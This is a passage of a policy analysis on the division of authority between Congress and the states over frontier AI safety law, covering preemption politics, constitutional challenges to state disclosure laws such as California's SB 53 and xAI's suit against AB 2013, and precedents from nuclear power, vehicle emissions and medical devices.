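Preemption divides the lawmakers whose votes a bill needs. Supporters of a national standard want one set of rules in return for accepting new duties, while many Democrats and safety groups refuse to give up state laws. Obernolte and Trahan first tried a broad but temporary bar on state laws, then a narrower one with no end date. Each concession to the states may win Democratic votes, but it gives companies and Republicans less reason to support the bill.

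Bills on AI also have to get through several committees, each of which can rewrite or ignore them. The June draft touched on labour, education, energy, criminal law and cybersecurity, which all have their own committees in the House. Introducing the frontier provisions separately made the task easier, but the Speaker still referred the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill had gone no further by September, and the midterm elections came little more than three months after its introduction.

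A bill also needs the President's signature, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto. When the June draft came out, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China. But on November 19, the day of the two House proposals, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

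Congress has enacted at least one AI bill despite these obstacles. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only enacted bill in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August. The act dealt with a harm that legislators could easily describe, and it gave states little reason to fear that it would override their own laws. A bill on frontier models would deal with harms that are harder to describe, and it would give states more reason to fear for their laws.

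### What will the new Congress change?

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Every pending bill expires with the old Congress, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then lead the committees and decide which bills get hearings and votes. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Obernolte, who chairs a House subcommittee on research and technology, will lose that position.

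Committee majorities can also issue subpoenas, so Congress needs no new legislation to demand the kind of internal safety records that Alabama and California have sought from OpenAI. Hearings based on those records might make it harder for members to vote against a bill.

Passing a law will still require Republican votes, because Democrats alone cannot overcome a Senate filibuster or override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the veto to push Democrats towards lighter regulation that Trump might sign. Democrats could instead attach safety duties to a bill he badly wants, such as the annual defence bill, as Republicans tried to do with preemption in 2025.

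With the change of majority, Democrats no longer have to fear that Republican leaders will pass a moratorium without them, so they have less reason to give up state laws in exchange for modest federal duties. Companies that want a national standard may have to accept stricter rules to get one. State duties will keep growing even if Congress does nothing. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress's term begins.

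## What does the Constitution let a state do about frontier AI?

Until Congress preempts state frontier safety laws, a developer challenging one has to argue that the Constitution itself forbids it. No court had ruled on such an argument by early December 2026. A judge would have to reason from older cases, the most relevant of which concern pork sales, lawyers' advertising, pregnancy centres and insurance policies from Nazi-era Europe.

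### Favouring local companies

Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. It is aimed mainly at protectionism. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), courts generally strike down a law that clearly discriminates against outsiders unless the state shows that the law is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose and that no reasonable, nondiscriminatory alternative exists.

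Frontier safety laws should pass this test easily. SB 53 applies the same thresholds to every company, and several of the developers it burdens most are Californian. New York and Illinois mostly regulate companies from elsewhere, but that doesn't make their laws discriminatory. In 1978, the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running petrol stations in the state, even though Maryland had no producers of its own, so the burden fell entirely on interstate companies.

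### The pork case

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is the leading authority on state laws that have effects outside the state. The case concerned California's Proposition 12, which about 63% of voters approved in 2018. The law bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in freely, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the initial cost would fall on businesses in other states. Pork producers estimated that compliance would raise costs at the farm by 9.2%.

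The producers conceded that the law treated Californian farmers the same as everyone else, but argued for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, pointed out that state tax, environmental and libel laws all change how people behave elsewhere, so the rule would threaten the kinds of laws that states have always passed. He read the older cases that seemed to support the producers as cases about protectionism. One of them involved a Connecticut law that tied beer prices in the state to prices in neighboring states.

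A narrower territorial limit may survive. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), four justices said an Illinois securities law was unconstitutional because it directly regulated transactions that took place wholly outside Illinois, between people with no connection to the state. Gorsuch distinguished that law from Proposition 12, which covers only pork that companies choose to sell in California. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention California, so a company with no customers, staff or computers there could try to challenge the law under *Edgar*, though no leading developer is in that position.

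#### Weighing costs against benefits

The producers also relied on the *Pike* test, under which a law that doesn't discriminate is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The justices disagreed about whether judges can weigh a moral benefit against a financial cost, and about whether the producers had alleged a substantial burden.

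| Justices | Can judges do the weighing? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Outcome they favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the claim continue |

The producers needed five justices to agree both that judges could weigh the law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits and that the alleged burden was substantial. Only four agreed with both points, but six accepted the first and five the second, so a developer could still bring a *Pike* claim against an AI law.

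A developer challenging the law might get further than the pork producers did. Justice Amy Coney Barrett refused to weigh the pork law's benefits against its burdens because she thought a moral objection to cruelty couldn't be compared with "dollars and cents". Deaths and property damage are easier to compare with the cost of compliance, so a judge who followed her reasoning might agree to try. The state could then claim a very large benefit, although the developer would dispute how much danger a published document removes.

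Challengers seldom win under *Pike* unless the law is covertly protectionist or interferes with transport. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that laws like Proposition 12 might violate parts of the Constitution that the producers hadn't raised, including the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which requires states to respect one another's laws and court judgments. The Court has not decided whether he is right, so a developer challenging a state AI law would have good reason to raise those arguments.

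### One training run for the whole country

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, thinks the pork case doesn't fit AI. In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025), he argues that farmers could, at least in theory, raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, but developers train a frontier model once, at enormous cost, for everyone. If California changes how a model is trained, it changes the product in all 50 states. Frazier (2025) told a House subcommittee the same month that "a pig is a pig", whereas a model trained under one state's rules will differ from one trained under another's.

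Frazier's argument describes AI training fairly well, but it makes the pork industry sound more flexible than the justices thought. Kavanaugh wrote that it would be "practically all but impossible" for farmers to separate pigs by destination, yet he still agreed that there is no automatic rule against state laws that have effects outside the state. Part of Gorsuch's opinion gives Frazier some support by listing separate production among the producers' options, although only three other justices joined that part. It also lists leaving the California market, which AI developers can do too.

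The single training run is therefore stronger as evidence of a heavy burden under *Pike* than as a reason to ignore *Ross*. In an opinion joined by three other justices, Chief Justice John Roberts was concerned that farmers who never wanted to sell in California would have to obey its rules. A developer could try to extend that concern to customers by showing that a California law would give people in Ohio a worse model or make them wait longer for it.

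SB 53 gives a developer little basis for a constitutional challenge. A company can publish the required framework without changing its model, and people in Ohio can ignore the document. Frazier himself told the subcommittee that states should be free to set disclosure duties "in particular contexts", although he meant the use of AI rather than its development. Even a rule about a model's behaviour may not require a company to train a separate model, because the company can add filters or restrict features by location after training.

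Frazier also argues that because all states are equal, California shouldn't gain power over other Americans from the size of its economy. In the U.S. Supreme Court's pork decision, Gorsuch used the same principle against the pork producers. He wrote for three justices that if a law became suspect because the state's market was too valuable for sellers to leave, voters in small states would have more power to regulate local sales than voters in large ones. That answer is convincing when a state regulates its own market, but less convincing for a law on training that takes place elsewhere.

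The objection to state training rules would be strongest if two states made incompatible demands. In 1959, the Court struck down an Illinois rule on truck mudguards, partly because drivers arriving from a state with a different standard would have needed two to four hours to change them. A developer under opposite orders from two states about the same training run would be worse off than the truck drivers, because it couldn't comply with each order in turn. No such conflict has arisen, because the three existing frontier safety laws share most of their text.

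Bullock opposed the 2025 moratorium but regards frontier development as largely an interstate matter that the federal government would ideally regulate. Legislators can act on that view, but a judge can't strike down a state law under the dormant Commerce Clause merely because Congress would regulate better.

### When may a state compel disclosure?

Frontier safety laws consist mainly of duties to publish and report, so the First Amendment is probably a greater threat to them than the Commerce Clause. It protects people and companies from being made to speak as well as from being silenced. How closely a court examines a compelled statement depends on the kind of statement:

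- **Plain facts about the company's own service.** In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" arrangements mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information of this kind if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome.
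- **Other commercial speech.** Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the state has to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than it needs to.
- **Speech that isn't commercial.** Courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which means the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive it.

California has lost several cases because it assumed that its laws fell into the first category. One law required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or cheap state services that included abortion. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* didn't cover the notice, because it described the state's services rather than the centres' own and because abortion is a controversial subject. The Court also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed centres, partly because California had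 shown only a hypothetical harm.

That second ruling could matter for laws on catastrophic risk, since no such catastrophe has happened yet. But states can now point to real incidents, such as the Hugging Face hack, that hadn't happened when California passed SB 53. The Court also said in *NIFLA* that it wasn't questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible".

California lost again over a social media law. AB 587 required large platforms to report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, along with figures on how they enforced their policies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2023), the federal trial court for the Eastern District of California refused to block the law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that decision in 2024 for the reports on these categories. It reasoned that a company can't explain what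 it counts as hate speech without taking a position on a political controversy, so the reports weren't commercial speech and the duty to make them probably failed strict scrutiny.

*NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided a few weeks earlier, is an even closer precedent. It concerned a California law that required online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the danger. The court held that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled companies to give opinions about harm and used those companies to discourage lawful content.

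SB 53 also makes companies assess danger and describe what they will do about it. California could reply that it isn't targeting opinions or lawful content, since its definition of catastrophic risk concerns weapons, crimes and loss of control. This is a good answer for duties on stolen model weights or escaped agents, but a weaker one where the danger lies in what a model tells people about biology, because assessing that danger partly means assessing content.

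Courts might therefore treat the duties in SB 53 differently. A report that someone stole a model's weights and a person died is a statement of fact. A developer's explanation of why it considers a risk acceptable is closer to an opinion, and the developer may feel that the state is forcing it to admit that its product could kill people. No court has decided which test applies to a safety framework.

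### The challenge to AB 2013

The closest thing to a test case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on publishing summaries of AI training data. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the law covers models released as far back as 2022 but exempts some models for security, aviation and defence. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, arguing that California was compelling it to speak and taking its trade secrets without compensation.

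xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A company that says a disclosure would ruin it, in other words, needs to explain which facts are secret and how a rival could use them.

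On free speech, Bernal found that xAI hadn't shown that the law regulated anything other than commercial speech, according to extracts published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). He reasoned that people choosing between AI models are entitled to consider what went into them, and he saw no plan to censor models based on their data. xAI had proposed the *Zauderer* test, which was strange because that test is normally easier for a state to pass. Bernal instead chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test, which the law probably satisfied anyway.

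Bernal's ruling was preliminary, and he cautioned that xAI could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute. The company might still win if it presents better evidence about its own data.

The case is now before the Ninth Circuit. In July, California told the court that AB 2013 is "classic commercial speech" regulation, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a group at Columbia University that often opposes government limits on speech, sided with California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with a coalition of 28 scholars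 and civil society groups, also supports the state.

xAI asked the appeals court again on November 18 to reverse Bernal's decision. The court had published no ruling by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

The ruling on AB 2013 could hurt SB 53 more than help it. AB 2013 requires companies to disclose what data they used, which is factual and plausibly of interest to customers. If even that duty is unconstitutional, SB 53's duty to publish judgements about catastrophic risk will be very hard to defend. If California wins, a developer can still argue that SB 53 requires judgements rather than facts. It can also point out that incident reports under SB 53 go to a state office and stay confidential, so customers can't use them to choose a model. California would then do better to defend the reports as ordinary safety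 regulation, like the accident reports that employers send to governments, than as consumer information.

### Foreign affairs and national security

The Constitution leaves foreign policy to the federal government, and courts have occasionally struck down state laws that interfered with it. *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) concerned an Oregon law that let people abroad inherit from Oregonians only if their governments met certain conditions, such as not confiscating the inheritance. State judges had used laws like this to pass judgement on communist countries. The Supreme Court held that Oregon had intruded into foreign affairs, without relying on a conflict with any statute or treaty.

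*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) looks more worrying for SB 53, because it concerned a disclosure law. California required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. The President's agreements with Germany and other countries favoured voluntary settlement, and the Court held, five to four, that California's law interfered with that policy.

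The doctrine still has some force in California. In 2012, the Ninth Circuit struck down a state law that gave victims of the Armenian genocide and their heirs more time to sue insurers, although it found no federal policy that directly conflicted with the law. The court thought California was expressing a position on a sensitive diplomatic matter.

A safety duty on a company in San Francisco is very different from the laws in these cases. SB 53 doesn't single out any foreign government or try to settle a historical grievance. The federal government could argue that it affects competition with China, but so do state taxes and electricity prices. In *Zschernig*, the Court accepted that states may pass laws with incidental effects abroad.

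Frazier told Congress that AI's threats to national security put frontier models "squarely and exclusively" under federal authority. His example was AI that helps people make biological weapons. The Supreme Court has never held that only the federal government may regulate a danger simply because it threatens the nation, and states routinely prosecute people for planning mass murder. No court has considered Frazier's argument about AI.

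A treaty or similar agreement could change the legal position. If the United States and China agreed to keep the results of certain dangerous tests secret, and New York made developers publish them, a developer would have a strong argument against the New York law under *Garamendi*. SB 53 reduces the risk of such a conflict by letting companies make redactions to protect national security or comply with federal law.

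### What can the President do without Congress?

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law, but it doesn't list executive orders. An executive order has legal force only if Congress or the Constitution gives the President authority to issue it, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Even in foreign affairs, a presidential instruction might not bind a state. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas didn't have to obey President Bush's instruction to state courts to follow an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners.

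Trump's December 2025 order therefore can't cancel SB 53, and it isn't written to do so. The administration would need a federal agency to preempt the law by regulation, and an agency can do that only within the authority Congress gave it. In 2019, a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. The FCC had said that it lacked the authority to impose such rules, and the court held that the agency therefore couldn't forbid states to impose them. An FCC standard for AI reporting would raise the same question of authority, because Congress has never clearly given the FCC power over AI models.

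#### Conditions on federal money

Congress can also offer states money on condition that they change their laws. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The condition must be clear enough that states know what they are accepting, relate to the purpose of the money, serve the general welfare and not require anything unconstitutional. Congress also can't coerce states by making an offer they can't realistically refuse. The Court found coercion in *NFIB v. Sebelius*, where states that declined to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, could have lost more than 10% of their budgets.

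The threat to withhold broadband money probably isn't coercive. California's total allotment is roughly $1.9 billion, less than 1% of the state's annual spending, and the December order threatens only part of it. The administration's bigger problem is that Congress put no condition about AI laws in the 2021 statute that created the programme, and the Senate removed such a condition from a bill in 2025.

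The President can't add the missing condition himself. In 2018, the Ninth Circuit held that Trump needed authorisation from Congress to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their help with immigration enforcement. The administration could answer that the broadband statute gives the NTIA some discretion over how states use leftover money. But it would still have to connect a state's rules on catastrophic risk to the purpose of extending internet access, which seems difficult. The agency hasn't issued its guidance, so no court has had a condition to review.

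#### Giving orders to states

Congress can't order a state to make or enforce a law. The Supreme Court calls such orders commandeering. It applied its rule against them in 1992 to a statute that pushed states to regulate radioactive waste, and in 1997 to one that made local police check the backgrounds of gun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it extended the rule to orders not to legislate, and struck down a federal ban on states authorising sports betting.

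A moratorium on state AI laws sounds like that kind of order. Hung argues that the 2025 version seemed to strain the constitutional limits of preemption because it would have shut states out whether or not their laws conflicted with a federal one. The argument is plausible but faces a serious obstacle in *Murphy* itself. The Court explained there that preemption is valid if Congress is using one of its powers to regulate private parties, however the statute is worded. It gave the example of the Airline Deregulation Act, which is phrased as a ban on state regulation of fares but in effect gives airlines a right to set them.

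A court could read a moratorium in the same way, as giving developers a federal right to build and sell AI free from certain state rules. Sensible drafters would state that right explicitly. The rule against commandeering would give California firmer protection if the federal government ordered the state's Office of Emergency Services to collect reports for a federal agency, or ordered its attorney general to enforce a federal AI law. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by letting state attorneys general choose whether to take part.

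### Three laws compared

Suppose a developer based in San Francisco trains a frontier model at a data centre in Texas and sells access to it in every state. The strength of the developer's constitutional challenge to a state law depends a good deal on what the law requires.

**Disclosure.** California's SB 53 requires the company to publish a framework and report incidents. The company can use much the same documents in New York and Illinois, and it can comply without changing its model, so a challenge under *Pike* would probably fail. The company's best argument is that the framework requirement compels it to state opinions about risk, and the outcome would depend on which free speech test the court applied.

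Illinois requires the company to pay an outsider to audit its compliance every year. This costs more than publishing a document, and separate audits for ten states could become a burden, but an audit doesn't change how the model works. The state should not require a local auditor, because in *Pike* the Court was especially suspicious of making a company do work in the state that it could do more efficiently elsewhere. That case concerned an Arizona order that required a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona. The free speech argument is narrower here, because the auditor reaches the findings and the company publishes only a summary.

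**A licence before training.** No state has such a law. If Illinois invented one, its chances would depend heavily on the wording:

- A licence only for training inside Illinois would be fairly safe, but the company could ignore it by training in Texas.
- A ban on selling unlicensed models in Illinois would resemble Proposition 12, because the state would be setting conditions on goods sold in its own market. The burden would be much heavier, though. The company would have to apply before it started training, or else give up the Illinois market for that model, and a slow decision could delay the model for the whole country.
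- A licence for training anywhere, even for models that never reach Illinois, would be close to what the plurality condemned in *Edgar*. It would probably fail.

Requiring a licence would compel less speech than SB 53 does, but the company could call it a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and courts are very hostile to those. Some appeals courts have treated computer source code as speech, but no court has decided whether training a frontier model is speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. If courts treated training only as industrial activity, the state would have much more freedom to license it.

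An Illinois licence could also be challenged as an intrusion on federal power over foreign affairs if officials considered the applicant's Chinese customers or the effect on American competitiveness, because the Supreme Court faulted Oregon for making that kind of judgement. A licence based only on security and testing would be easier to defend.

| Constitutional limit | SB 53's disclosure duties | Yearly audit | Licence before training |
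|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | No obvious problem | No problem unless auditors must be local | No problem if terms are equal |
| Burden outside the state | Small | Moderate, growing if many states require audits | Potentially very large |
| Free speech | Serious dispute over opinions about risk | Narrower dispute over the published summary | Possible prior restraint |
| Foreign affairs | Remote | Remote | Depends on the grounds for refusal |
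| Likely result | Most duties survive | Probably survives | Doubtful unless limited to local training or sales |

### Writing a law that will survive

Disclosure is the safest of the three options for a state overall, although it is the most vulnerable to a compelled speech claim. Even if a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, it could leave the duty to report incidents in force. A licensing system could not survive in part this way, because all of it depends on the state's power to refuse a license.

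A legislature that wanted to reduce these risks would ask developers for events, test results and existing policies before it asked for opinions. It would let them use their own words, allow redactions, accept reports written for other governments and apply the law only to developers that do business in the state. SB 53 has several of these features. Each developer writes its own framework and can sometimes meet a federal reporting standard instead of California's.

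A law drafted this way can't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. A ban on selling such a model within the state might also be constitutional, because the Court reaffirmed in *Ross* that a state may generally keep products it considers harmful out of its own market, as long as it doesn't discriminate.

New York dropped a ban of this kind from the RAISE Act. Pressure from developers and worries about innovation could explain that choice just as well as fear of losing in court. If a state passed a sales ban, courts could decide for the first time how far *Ross* extends to frontier AI.

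## How was authority divided for earlier hazardous technologies?

Congress has usually put a federal agency in charge of a new technology's gravest dangers, but it has seldom shut the states out completely. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examines technologies from nuclear power to genetically modified food. It finds that Congress rarely displaced state law without a federal replacement and rarely took over a whole policy area. The 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal scheme in exchange, would have broken sharply with that history.

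Their study mostly covers technologies on which Congress acted, so it is less informative about subjects Congress left to the states. The table adds one of these, the duty to tell people when someone steals their data.

| Technology | How long states acted first | What Congress supplied | What states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Not at all on safety | Licensing, safety rules and an insurance scheme | Need for power, cost, land use and injury claims |
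| Vehicle emissions | 1959 to 1967, mainly in California | National emissions standards | California's own standards, which other states may copy |
| Aviation | Decades, alongside federal regulators | A single agency for the airspace | Matters such as airport zoning |
| Medical devices | 1970 to 1976 in California | Federal review of devices | Some injury claims |
| Electricity | 1907 to 1935 | A regulator for interstate and wholesale power | Retail sales and power within the state |
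| Data breach notices | Since 2002 | No general law | Nearly everything |

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the closest match to frontier AI, because an accident could harm people far from the plant and few people have the expertise to judge the danger. The federal government had a monopoly on the technology until 1954, when Congress let private companies own reactors under federal licences.

In 1959, Congress allowed states to take over some regulation of radioactive materials, but not of the more hazardous ones. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed these materials, had advised that it was "not likely that any State would be prepared to deal with them". Justice Byron White quoted this advice in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984).

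In exchange, Congress gave the public an expert regulator. It also set up a compensation scheme through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators could be required to carry up to $60 million in private insurance, and the government would pay the next $500 million. The Act capped total liability for one accident at $560 million. The scheme made it more certain that victims would receive some payment, and it protected the industry from bankruptcy.

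#### California's ban on new reactors

In 1976, California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. Two utilities sued. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with them that the federal government had "occupied the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from a few powers that Congress had expressly given to the states. But the justices upheld the ban, because states still decided whether they needed more power, which kinds of plants to license, how to use land and what customers should pay.

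The ban survived because California gave an economic reason for it. Reactors stored their spent fuel in pools meant for short-term use. If the pools filled up, a reactor might have to shut down, which made nuclear plants a poor investment. A committee of the state legislature had called the problem "largely economic". The utilities pointed out that the ban grew out of a ballot proposal that was more clearly about safety, but the Court declined to search for the legislature's true motive.

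The odd result was that California could refuse every new reactor but couldn't require a utility to build a safer one. In *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, Tarlock agreed with the outcome but criticised the Court for giving little useful guidance on preemption. The criticism is fair, because a test based on a law's stated purpose can let legislators avoid preemption by choosing their words carefully.

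If Congress divided authority over AI in the same way, Illinois could refuse a data centre because its grid couldn't supply enough power, but not because officials feared the models trained there. California could hardly defend SB 53 as an economic measure, because the law is explicitly about catastrophic risk. The power to refuse a site would also be much less useful than it is for reactors, because a developer could train its model elsewhere and still sell it in the state.

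#### The Silkwood case

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma. In November 1974, tests over three days found plutonium on her body and then in her apartment. She died in a car accident the following week, and her father sued the plant's owner, Kerr-McGee, under state law. A jury awarded $505,000 for the contamination and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

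Kerr-McGee argued that punishing a company for unsafe conduct regulates safety, which only the federal government could do. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, but left the company free to argue that $10 million was too much. Congress had given people injured by radiation no federal right to sue, and the debates over the Price-Anderson Act showed that legislators expected state injury law to apply. Justice White acknowledged a "tension" between exclusive federal regulation and state damages, but thought Congress had chosen to tolerate it.

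Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, found this incoherent because Congress had kept states out for lack of technical expertise, yet a jury could now impose a huge penalty for precautions it considered inadequate. The facts partly supported him. Federal investigators had found only one violation connected with the incident, a missing record of the dates of two urine samples. But other evidence suggested that the plant couldn't account for as much of its plutonium as the rules required.

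*Silkwood* suggests that Congress could take over safety rules for frontier AI without ending state lawsuits against developers. The precedent would help an injured person seeking damages more than it would help California in its case against OpenAI, because a court order changing how the company tests its models could directly contradict a federal rule.

In 1990, the U.S. Supreme Court also let a nuclear laboratory technician sue her employer for retaliation under state law. The Court reasoned that the state law wasn't motivated by safety and had too little direct effect on nuclear safety decisions to be preempted. California's general whistleblower law would pass a similar test more easily than the whistleblower section of SB 53, which exists to expose catastrophic risks.

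#### How AI differs from nuclear power

When Congress gave the federal government sole authority over nuclear safety, it had no established state safety rules to displace. With AI, three states legislated before Congress did. AI has also never been a federal monopoly, since private companies built the frontier models and employ many of the people who understand them.

The federal government also had, and still has, a strong regulator for nuclear power. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear facility. CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, has no comparable powers over developers. Even so, Fu and Phillips-Robins think federal agencies can recruit AI specialists far more easily than states can, and those agencies already employ weapons experts. The nuclear precedent therefore supports federal leadership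 once a capable regulator exists, but gives little support for displacing state law before then.

### Vehicle emissions

California ordered its health officials to set standards for car exhaust in 1959, before any federal law on the subject. Carmakers opposed the state's rules, then argued that smoggy Los Angeles was a special case. They asked for national standards only after New York and Pennsylvania began considering rules of their own. Congress authorised federal standards in 1965 and in 1967 barred states from setting their own.

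California's members of Congress negotiated an exception, arguing that the state had unusually bad air and more experience than anyone else in regulating exhaust. The Clean Air Act's waiver is open only to a state that had adopted emissions standards before March 30, 1966. California was the only state that had, though the waiver provision doesn't name it.

California's standards must be at least as protective overall as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must then grant a waiver unless it finds that California's judgement about protectiveness is arbitrary, that the state doesn't need separate standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that its standards are inconsistent with the section of the Clean Air Act on federal standards. California had made more than 100 requests by 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and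 the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). The EPA had refused one request, in 2008, and withdrawn one waiver, in 2019.

Other states can't write their own standards, but they can copy California's. Under *42 USC 7507*, the copy must be identical, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards. States must also give carmakers at least two years' notice. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40% of new cars and other light vehicles registered in 2023.

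Several states have argued that California's privilege violates the equality of the states. Jones Day's *DC Circuit Court of Appeals Rejects Challenge to California's Limits* reports that a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2024 because Congress has full authority over interstate commerce. Congress could presumably give California a similar privilege over AI, though Frazier objects that a large state shouldn't govern everyone else.

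If Congress created such a waiver and allowed only the federal standard and exact copies of SB 53, New York would have to give up its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and Illinois its yearly audit.

#### Can Washington take the waiver back?

In 2025, Congress cancelled California's authority to ban petrol-powered vehicles after 2035, a decision California is challenging in court. In June 2026, the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one from 2009, under a procedure that lets the Senate repeal federal regulations by a simple majority. California argued that a waiver isn't a regulation, and on September 2 a federal judge provisionally blocked the move (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*).

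In November, senior Senate Republicans asked an appeals court to overturn the judge's ruling, according to *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026). They lose their majority in January, so they have little time to use a favourable decision. A waiver for AI could be attacked in the same way after any election.

#### How AI differs from car exhaust

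California needed its own emissions standards partly because its smog was worse than other states'. A pandemic started with the help of AI would be no worse in Los Angeles than in Chicago, so California can't claim a special local need for its own AI rules. It has a stronger claim to special experience, since it passed the first frontier AI safety law.

A federal agency would struggle to decide whether California's AI rules were as protective as its own, because nobody can measure a model's catastrophic risk the way regulators measure exhaust emissions and compare them with a limit.

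### Aviation and medical devices

Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, after fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft that were flying under different rules. Aircraft sharing airspace need the same rules, so the case for a single authority was unusually strong. If another state required different safety reports from those under SB 53, AI developers would have more paperwork, but the difference wouldn't itself cause an accident.

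Even in aviation, Congress didn't settle everything at once. According to Bullock, courts, legislatures and federal agencies took several decades to work out who should regulate airport noise, as jets became common and airports grew. He argues that nobody could have decided this soon after the invention of the aeroplane, and that Congress should preempt state AI laws in the same gradual way, one narrow category at a time. His argument is persuasive for most uses of AI but less reassuring for catastrophic risk. Legislators could learn from noisy airports before much harm was done, but they might not learn how to regulate AI-made weapons until one had killed many people.

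Medical devices are the best precedent for a company that wants broad preemption. California had required approval of new devices since 1970. In 1976, after several high-profile accidents, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) much stronger powers over devices and barred states from setting different requirements. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this provision also blocks many injury claims over devices that passed the FDA's most thorough review, so a patient hurt by one of those devices can have less legal protection than Karen Silkwood's father had.

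The FDA employs thousands of scientists, and a manufacturer has to satisfy it before selling a high-risk device. Bullock points out that the breadth of the preemption matches the detail of the federal scheme. By that logic, developers that want comparable protection from state law would have to accept comparable federal control, which few of them would welcome. Bullock thinks FDA-style licensing of frontier AI is probably a bad idea. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame both the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for slowing innovation.

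The FDA's methods would also be hard to transfer to frontier models. Doctors can test a pacemaker for its one purpose on patients who need it, but a frontier model has countless uses, and no clinical trial could test whether it would cause a catastrophe.

### When states went first

Towns regulated the first electric companies, and states began to take over in 1907. Courts then struck down state rules on electricity sold across state lines, which left part of the industry with no effective regulator. In 1935, Congress passed the Federal Power Act, which gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales and in-state transmission to the states.

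Something similar could happen with AI if courts struck down part of SB 53 and Congress replaced it. But Congress would have trouble finding an equally clear boundary. A sale of electricity is either wholesale or retail, whereas a frontier developer may train a model, use it internally and sell it to the public in the same month.

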